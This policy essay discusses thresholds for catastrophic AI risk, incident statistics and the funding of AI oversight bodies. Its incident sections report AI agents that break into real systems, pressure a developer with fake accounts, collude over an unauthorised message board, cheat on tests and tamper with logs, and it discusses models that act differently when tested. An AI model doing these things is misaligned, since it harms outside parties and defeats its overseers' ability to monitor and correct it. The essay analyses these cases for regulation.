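| Chinese content standard | Threshold | Government | Formally recommended, but used by regulators |

Wherever a law on catastrophic AI risk is in force, the developer makes the first decision, and only the EU has given a public body clear power to overrule it.

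### Should developers set the level?

The best argument for letting developers set the acceptable level of risk is that governments don't yet know enough to set it. There is no accident record for AI catastrophes and no accepted way to calculate their probability. A legislature that wrote "1 in 100,000 per year" into law today would be guessing, and companies would hire analysts to produce estimates that met the limit. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 knew similarly little about the risks they faced, and they sensibly started with procedures.

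Developers also know their models best, and the technology changes faster than statutes. SB 53 already requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. If several companies publish different thresholds, regulators can compare them and later adopt the ones that work. The NRC similarly tried out its goals for two years before adopting them. A bad limit could also force companies to spend their effort on the wrong danger.

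Supporters of this approach can also argue that a self-chosen promise is better than none. Before 2026 a company could abandon its framework without telling anyone, but California now requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The main argument against letting developers set their own thresholds is that they don't bear most of the risk. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have dealt with the company, while its shareholders profit from an early release. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious developer may lose customers to one with looser thresholds. California requires a company to explain a change to its framework, but nobody in the state has the power to reject the explanation.

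Letting each developer decide how much risk to accept also leaves the total risk uncontrolled. If five developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, the public faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 200. No single company is responsible for that total, just as nobody was responsible for the combined risk from American high-containment laboratories.

In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the New York City Council. 張 reports that none could state clearly how likely their systems were to cause catastrophic harm, and none would promise to hold back a model automatically if it had not passed an independent safety test. Their uncertainty may well have been honest, but it is a reason for more caution and outside scrutiny. It also weakens the claim that developers know best and should be trusted to choose an acceptable level of risk,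 since they cannot tell whether they are meeting one.

On balance, it makes sense for developers to propose the technical thresholds for now, because they can measure what their models do. But knowing the models gives a company no special right to decide how much danger the public should accept. Governments can separate these two decisions without choosing a risk limit themselves. New York's new office can require developers to publish further information that helps safety and transparency. It could use that power to make each company state the yearly chance of a catastrophe it considers acceptable, at least as a range, and explain how its thresholds keep the risk below that.

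## Whether a measurable safety goal for AI can be written

A government could easily write a numerical safety goal for AI, but its regulator would need a way to tell whether developers meet it. Nobody can yet calculate the yearly risk from an AI model as engineers do for a reactor. The main proposals therefore use a risk limit to choose a target that is easier to measure, as the NRC does with core damage.

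### From a risk limit to a capability limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities that a regulator could limit. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A model's capabilities are a better guide, and companies can test them. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what matters to the public, but estimates of it are unreliable. The paper recommends using a risk limit to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then relying mainly on capability tests.

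An invented calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a government decides that one model may add at most 1 in 400,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic. Analysts estimate a 1 in 50 chance each year that a group of novices tries to make a dangerous virus with the model's help. They put the chance that the group gets past the model's safeguards at 1 in 20, and the chance that it manages every laboratory step except the hardest at 1 in 100. If the model raises novices' success at the hardest step by 25 percentage points, the added risk is exactly at the limit:

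1/50 × 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/4 = 1/400,000 per year

If novices succeed 5 percent of the time without help, the developer must add safeguards once they succeed 30 percent of the time with the model. An EU official could use a calculation like this to explain why a developer's chosen limit of 60 percent was too high. But if attempts are ten times as likely as the analysts thought, the limit should be 7.5 percent instead of 30.

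Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests, before going ahead.

Setting a risk limit in advance, even an uncertain one, makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths, also lets the company compare them. With capability tests alone, it might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

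Later work has borrowed more of the nuclear method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm, place the likelihood and severity of each in a band, and write down their assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, some of which it divides further, much as a reactor assessment breaks an accident into smaller failures. But it states the claims in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", so readers can't multiply them to get an overall probability.

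### An illustration with the nuclear rule

What would happen if a government copied the NRC's number? The following is an illustration and not anybody's proposal. The NRC's objective for prompt deaths allows a reactor to add 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, or about 5 in 10 million a year. AI can affect people anywhere, so its "neighbours" are all 8 billion people alive:

8,000,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 4,000 expected deaths per year

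AI could cause that average in very different ways:

| What happens | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Risk to each person per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate accidents | Certain | 4,000 | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 |
| One global catastrophe | 1 in 2,000 | 8 million | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 |
| Human extinction | 5 in 10 million | 8 billion | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 |

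Individual risk is the chance of the event multiplied by the share of people it kills. In the table, the chance falls by the same factor as the share rises, so individual risk is the same in every row. Someone who cared only about their own survival this year would have no reason to prefer one row to another.

A government has good reasons to prefer 4,000 deaths a year to a 5 in 10 million annual chance of human extinction, which comes to about 1 in 20,000 over a century. After a year with 4,000 deaths, investigators can find the causes and engineers can fix them. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it and would prevent every later generation from existing. How much weight those future people deserve is an ethical question that can't be settled by calculating risk, but anyone who writes a goal that treats the two risks alike takes a position on it by default.

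A government therefore needs a separate goal for societal risk, with a lower permitted frequency for larger disasters. Copying an existing goal doesn't work well. The Dutch nuclear limit sets the permitted yearly frequency of an accident at 1 in 1,000 divided by the square of the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths, it would allow one extinction in about 64,000 billion billion years, and no evidence could show that such a limit was met. Existing limits also differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous goods in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for some Swiss installations.

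The alternative is to weigh risks against benefits. International shipping regulators did this by using airline revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applying that ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use. A legislature would probably have to choose a number by judgement, as the NRC's commissioners did with 0.1 percent.

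### Dividing the goal among developers

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a government allows a yearly chance of 1 in a million for AI disasters that kill more than a million people. It keeps half of this in reserve for foreign developers, new companies and dangers that nobody has listed. Five domestic developers share the rest equally:

1/2,000,000 × 1/5 = 1/10,000,000 per year each

If each developer then splits its share equally among the four dangers in the EU's code of practice, the limit for biological weapons and similar threats is 1 in 40 million. Narrower categories need stricter limits. The FAA once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A combined limit is easier to meet because a company can reduce whichever risks are cheapest to reduce.

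Equal shares would be simple but hard to defend if one company had half the users or a much more capable model. Shares based on capability would be fairer, but the government would have to revise them whenever a developer released a better model. It would also need the reserve, because without it a sixth developer would reduce everyone else's share.

How a regulator measures each company's contribution matters even more. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the increase in risk that a model causes. They warn that this could encourage recklessness if companies take their competitors' models into account. Suppose five models can all give the same dangerous help. If one developer withdrew its model, an attacker would use another, so each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk. All five models would pass, and the danger would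 remain. The regulator should compare the risk with what it would be if none of the five models gave that help, and divide the difference among them.

### Missing failure statistics

The most obvious objection to any such number is that no AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record from which to estimate a rate. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of their proposal. Their answer, like that of reactor engineers in the 1970s, is to count smaller failures and near misses, some of which occurred in 2026.

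The best rate comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

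Nine in 43 is 21 percent, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 10 to 35 percent. That is precise enough to show that the model was unfit to run in those conditions, but it doesn't show how often it would misbehave on other tasks or with its safeguards on.

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September are harder to turn into a rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

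Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 almost entirely because of which transcripts were counted, and in most of the 481 million the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. A regulator that wanted an incident rate would have to define what counts as an opportunity, as aviation did when it chose flight hours.

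The scan's reliability is uncertain too. It found all four known incidents, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. A better check would be to plant several hundred disguised examples among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

The largest incident raises another problem for the arithmetic. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test, and they later tried to tamper with logs.

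It is unclear whether a regulator should count one failure or 700, because the agents shared information and their failures were therefore not independent, like those of two generators that draw on the same fuel tank. Multiplying each agent's small chance of failure would have badly underestimated the chance that hundreds would fail together.

Counting incidents also helps less if nobody knows what caused them. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to a security failure and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An ordinary risk assessment can deal with the security failure, since misconfigured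 networks are common enough to count, but the two model faults may become more or less frequent with each new model.

A more ambitious reply is to estimate the risk without waiting for failures. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, on estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's internal workings, even if no test has produced that behaviour. If this succeeded, it would give AI something close to a reactor's calculated frequency of core damage. Winer hopes the method will work but says several parts are missing, so regulators can't rely on it yet.

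### Deliberate misuse

The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because a terrorist can try again after a failure and look for the weakest safeguard. Estimating the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack has the same problem.

One step toward a measurable goal is to separate what a developer can measure from what it can't. A company can hire testers to attack its safeguards and report how often they succeed. It can't know how many groups want to build a weapon, but intelligence agencies may have some idea, so the government could specify the attackers that every developer must assume. The NRC already does this for physical security. It defines the kind of armed attack a nuclear plant must repel, then stages mock attacks.

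Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, and having a different assessor estimate the probability of each. This makes it harder for one person to adjust the overall estimate until it meets the limit. Each assessor has to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, however, because a group skilled enough to acquire a virus is more likely than most to be able to release it.

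Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk. A developer can measure such downtime exactly, and a regulator could require weekly checks for it, much as the FAA requires checks for hidden faults in aircraft. Weekly checks that detect the fault would limit a gap to at most seven days, and the regulator could set this rule without estimating how many terrorists there are.

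### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike a pump, which works the same whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats it as a problem for fixed tests.

The British incident shows why AI safety is hard to measure in practice. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. If training was responsible, the risk fell, but if the models recognized the test, the risk may be the same and the test no longer measures it.

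A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude, the test instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, and it attacked real systems. So a regulator can't simply assume that test results are too favourable and add a correction.

OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, simulations of real use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use is the most convincing method because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but it works best for behaviour that happens often. The objection is still largely unanswered for a model that waits for a rare opportunity to escape human control. Such a model could have a perfect record until then, and the rule of three would give false reassurance because the past trials would not resemble that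 opportunity.

### What METR's review could confirm

The best evidence of what an outsider can now verify comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

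The August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

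A method can't show that a developer meets a safety goal if it would give the same result whether the risk was low or high. The review's main reason for reassurance will also stop applying as models improve. If a model is safe because it lacks an ability, every improvement reduces the safety margin, and Anthropic warns in its report that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

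When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had much better access, but the public got less of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with legal powers could see such evidence without publishing it, as the FAA does with manufacturers' designs, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator.

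### Rapid change

The models a legislature has in mind may be obsolete by the time it agrees on a limit. Anthropic changed its own thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the roughly six months between its February and August reports. Its best tests of research tasks had also become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

This is a good argument against writing test scores into law, but a weaker one against writing a safety goal. The acceptable chance of a disaster does not have to change when models improve. A regulator could keep the goal fixed and revise the capability limits used to meet it, much as the NRC has used different subsidiary targets for new kinds of reactor.

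It could also inspect companies on a schedule instead of waiting for each release. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. In its June progress report, METR (2026) judged that, for misalignment, assessing a whole company periodically was much more promising than assessing one model when it becomes public. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the model could misbehave during that time.

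Periodic assessment works only if nothing drastic happens between assessments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly start improving themselves much faster. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. If Cotra is right, a yearly safety goal would need a rule that triggers a new assessment as soon as certain warning signs appear.

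### False precision

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research less than twofold. But in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

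Such methods can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a rule that treated the two numbers differently would be arbitrary. Critics of numerical goals fear that a probability of catastrophe would be far worse, because it would look scientific but rest on guesses. Companies would also have a reason to choose the guesses that let them pass.

A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring developers to estimate risk as a range and acting on the upper end. If the limit is a 1 in a million chance of disaster per year and a developer estimates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, it has not shown that it meets the limit. The developer can then gather better evidence or add safeguards. This rule gives developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty, but the regulator must check that they report the range honestly.

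Rating risk in words also involves guesswork. When Anthropic's risk rating rose from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether the company thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. They would have learned more from a numerical range, even a wide one.

### Four alternatives to a risk number

A regulator could instead copy the rules for aviation software, which require more development work where failure would be more serious. This approach could start without a failure rate, but the aviation checklist would not transfer. It checks whether tests have run every instruction in a program, and almost any question put to a typical neural network runs nearly all of them. A general-purpose model is also difficult to grade by severity. The same model may correct a student's essay and control a company's network, so a strict reading of the rules would put every frontier model in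 the top level.

Containment levels, which biologists match to the danger of an organism, fit some AI work better. A developer would test what a model can do and then isolate it accordingly. Anthropic's policy already links capabilities to safety measures in roughly this way. An inspector could have found the faulty internet connection behind the four break-ins before the tests began, without knowing the model's motives. But containment is mainly useful inside a laboratory. Once a company sells access to a model, the remaining barriers are filters and monitoring, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't take them back.

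Incident-rate targets would use the fastest-growing evidence. A regulator might allow no more than one serious unauthorised action per million hours of agents' work. If all agents together worked 100 million hours a year, that limit would allow up to 100 incidents, enough for the regulator to notice if the rate doubled. But a company can lower its measured rate by looking less carefully. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it searched more transcripts. The regulator would have to set the search method and test it with planted examples. Even an accurate rate would be weak evidence about the risk of disasters that differ in kind from the common incidents.

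The last alternative is to give an expert body a broad goal and let it work out the details. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)* (weeatquince, 2022) proposed a well-funded, independent regulator with very high-level goals, modelled on Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Companies could demonstrate safety in any way they liked, and inspectors would check a sample of their projects. By 2022 weeatquince had doubts about many of the original proposals but still strongly favoured this one, partly because such a regulator could step in during an emergency.

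This approach is best suited to rapid change, since experts can update their requirements without new legislation. But it has the same weakness as "adequate protection" in American nuclear law, and it depends on recruiting experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

Cotra argues that even experts lack the evidence to set standards, and that outside researchers should first investigate how companies manage the risk and publish as much as possible. Evidence from METR's reviews supports this argument for detailed rules about loss of control, but the argument is a less convincing reason to postpone the goal itself. Officials who don't know how much risk is too much can't decide which evidence is worth collecting, or when they have enough to let a company proceed.

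A regulator can combine the four alternatives with a risk goal. It could impose containment rules on laboratories now, collect incident rates under a common definition, and require more safety work for models with more dangerous abilities. It could also publish its societal goal as a range. At first, it could use that goal as the NRC uses its own, to judge whether the rules are strict enough rather than to decide on individual releases.

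## The budgets and staff of AI oversight bodies

A regulator that inspected AI laboratories, collected incident rates and checked developers' risk estimates would need specialists. Most of the bodies that governments have set up for AI are small. The best known ones, in the United States and Britain, can test models and report what they find, but they cannot order a company to act, as a regulator can.

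| Body | Type | Money | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Testing | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Less than a third of the British institute's | None, companies volunteer |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Testing | Roughly $80–90 million a year | More than three times CAISSI's | None, companies volunteer |
| AI Office (European Union) | Regulator | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | Can demand documents, test models, and have the Commission fine developers |
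| National authorities in EU countries | Regulators | "Adequate", by law | "Sufficient", by law | Enforce the rules on high-risk uses |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Receives reports | No sum in SB 53 | No number in SB 53 | None, the attorney general seeks penalties |
| New AI office (New York) | Regulator | Part of the Department of Financial Services | No number in the law | Registers developers and writes rules |

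The British figure is an estimate from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also counts a loan, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's.

The extra money seems to produce results. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. This is only rough evidence, because companies choose what to list and CAISSI may have reported findings in secret. The British institute also has better connections within government. Its chief technology officer has advised the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

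The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers in the table, but its staff also work on research funding and on helping companies adopt AI, so well under 125 people are available to check frontier models. The AI Act requires national authorities to have "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and enough permanent staff who understand AI, cybersecurity and data protection. Like the aviation and nuclear rules on staffing, it doesn't specify a number of staff, but it does require each government to report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate.

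### CAISSI's $10 million

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) belongs to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Its present name follows Trump's order on terminology.

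For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI less and still follow the instruction. NIST's whole budget was $1.85 billion, about 185 times that maximum.

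FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISSI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. CAISSI has since borrowed another $10 million, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million.

The centre is well regarded for a body of its size. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five companies take part voluntarily.

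### The bills to expand it

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026.

The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. A second amendment would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire on special terms. Obernolte withdrew both. According to Roll Call, he admitted that nobody could yet say "exactly how much money is required". The chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

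The bill stayed at $20 million although the sponsor and the chairman both wanted more money. Transformer attributes this to a House procedure that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is currently $20 million for CAISSI. The figure therefore reflects a budget rule, not an estimate of what the centre's work would cost. Transformer reports that the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, whereas the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records that Obernolte offered and then withdrew them.

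By voice vote, the committee gave the centre new duties covering standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. It added no money for this work. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on reimbursing loans.

In July Obernolte told a hearing that the right sum would be "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that the centre could use more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more elsewhere. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader House draft would provide $300 million over three years.

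Besides limiting the centre's budget, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let it hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary. It could hire others on ordinary terms. Testing would stay voluntary, publication would be optional, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. The section creating it would expire after five years.

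Another clause, which has received too little attention, would bar federal, state and local governments from using the information a developer gives the centre to regulate the activity concerned. Confidentiality encourages companies to be open, as it does when airlines share data on near misses. But the FAA can inspect an airline and find the same fault independently. If CAISSI learned from a developer's files that a model could help somebody build a weapon, officials would know about the danger but might have no independent evidence to act on.

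The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, its shortage of staff, and the goals and measures used to judge its work. A good report would contain much of the workload estimate that Obernolte lacked.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the Senate's 2027 proposal on 12 November 2026 as five spending bills. The bill that covers the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and science agencies totals about $81 billion. Even $100 million for CAISSI would be about 0.12 percent of that. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, among other fields. Negotiations continue, and the current stopgap funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.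 A stopgap normally keeps agencies at about the previous year's level, so another one would probably leave CAISSI near $10 million.

### Lost directors and unpublished reports

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his NIST job, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

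The public also learned less about the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that in June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's latest AI order. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November the centre was still not publishing its research.

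Now that the government has stopped all the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is doing good work with too little money or doing little work at all, and Congress has less evidence for deciding its budget. There may be good reasons to withhold parts of a report, such as a method for defeating a model's safeguards, but those reasons don't explain why the government needed to stop every report.

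### Should the White House direct the centre?

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy.

Supporters argue that a closer connection to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in 2026 support the claim about prominence. Transformer reports that the government's decision to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISSI had apparently tested the model days before, but its results seem to have made little difference. A centre inside the White House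 would at least be present for such discussions.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, or let politics decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on these questions. The removal of Burns and the halt to the reports give the critics grounds for their concern. An informal arrangement is also harder to check than an official one, since it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

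The centre can be heard in the White House without working for it. H.R. 9363 would give the centre's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and allow the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would provide most of the benefit that supporters want, but it would not protect a director who delivered bad news, because the bill sets no fixed term for the job.

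Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or defence department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, so the centre has a mild version of the conflict that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The bill allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study whether to take the centre out of NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that could provide sustained, independent assessments and coordinate emergency responses.

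### How many people would an AI regulator need?

The workload formula can produce the kind of estimate that Congress was missing. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a national regulator reviews 30 models a year, reads 400 incident reports and supervises ten developers:

| Task | Number per year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews | 30 | 3,000 | 90,000 |
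| Incident reports | 400 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Supervision of developers | 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| All tasks | | | 150,000 |

At 1,500 productive hours per person, the regulator needs

150,000 ÷ 1,500 = 100 staff

If 100 staff each cost $350,000 a year, including overheads, the total is $35 million before any computing costs. CAISI's appropriation of $10 million would pay for about 28 such people, who could review 14 models a year if they did nothing else. An appropriation of $20 million would pay for enough people to review 28 models.

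Every number in the calculation is uncertain, but some matter more than others. This table changes one assumption at a time, over a range that seems plausible:

| Assumption | Range | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per model review | 1,000 to 10,000 | $21 million to $84 million |
| Cost per person | $250,000 to $500,000 | $25 million to $50 million |
| Incident reports per year | 100 to 1,600 | $32 million to $49 million |
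| Hours supervising each developer | 2,000 to 8,000 | $30 million to $44 million |

The hours per review matter most, because reviews already take 60 percent of the time and nobody knows how thorough they need to be. Running existing tests on a slightly improved model might take 1,000 hours, while designing new tests, trying to break the safeguards and searching records for misbehaviour could take 10,000. As with airline inspections, the right number of hours depends on how much risk the safety goal allows.

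The cap on experts could matter as much as the money. If half the hours in each review need experts the centre can recruit only on special terms, 30 reviews would require 30 such experts. The bill allows only 15, so the centre could complete only 15 reviews, even with a budget of $100 million.

AI could do some of the work, as it did when Anthropic used Claude to search millions of its own transcripts. This would save staff time but increase computing costs. Someone would also have to check the results, particularly if the model came from the company under review.

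### Who should pay?

Appropriations suit a voluntary testing body better than fees do. If CAISSI charged by the hour, a company could avoid the bill by declining to take part, and the most careful developers would pay the most. Fees become practical once the law makes testing compulsory.

The industry could easily afford a levy. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. A levy of 0.1 percent would have raised

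$17 billion × 0.001 = $17 million

from one company in three months, almost half the yearly budget in the illustration. Four such quarters would raise $68 million, nearly twice the budget.

A fixed rate would be a poor way to set the budget, however. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $1.4 billion, so the levy would have raised only $1.4 million. The regulator's workload did not grow twelvefold in that year, and it wouldn't halve if revenue did. It would be better to calculate the budget from the workload and divide it among developers, as the NRC does among reactors. If Anthropic earned 40 percent of the covered companies' revenue, it would pay $14 million of the $35 million, or about 0.02 percent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

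Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much oversight a company needs. A small developer could build a dangerous model, and a developer that gives its models away may earn little from them. A minimum charge for each model reviewed would partly solve this, though it would be a greater burden on small companies.

The EU already charges large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act. The yearly fee may not exceed 0.05 percent of a platform's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar cap would have exempted Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when it lost money despite $17 billion in revenue. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. A legislature that wants an AI levy should therefore put the formula in the law or state clearly who may write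 it.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new AI office, already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, so the state has an existing funding model to start from.

No single source of money is enough for an AI regulator. Developers could pay for reviews and supervision, while the legislature paid for research, work on foreign models and emergencies. The law would also need to set a minimum public contribution that grew with the regulator's workload. The FDA's minimum rises only with inflation. These measures would not stop a government from blocking the regulator's spending or dismissing its director.

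### Building capacity before writing rules

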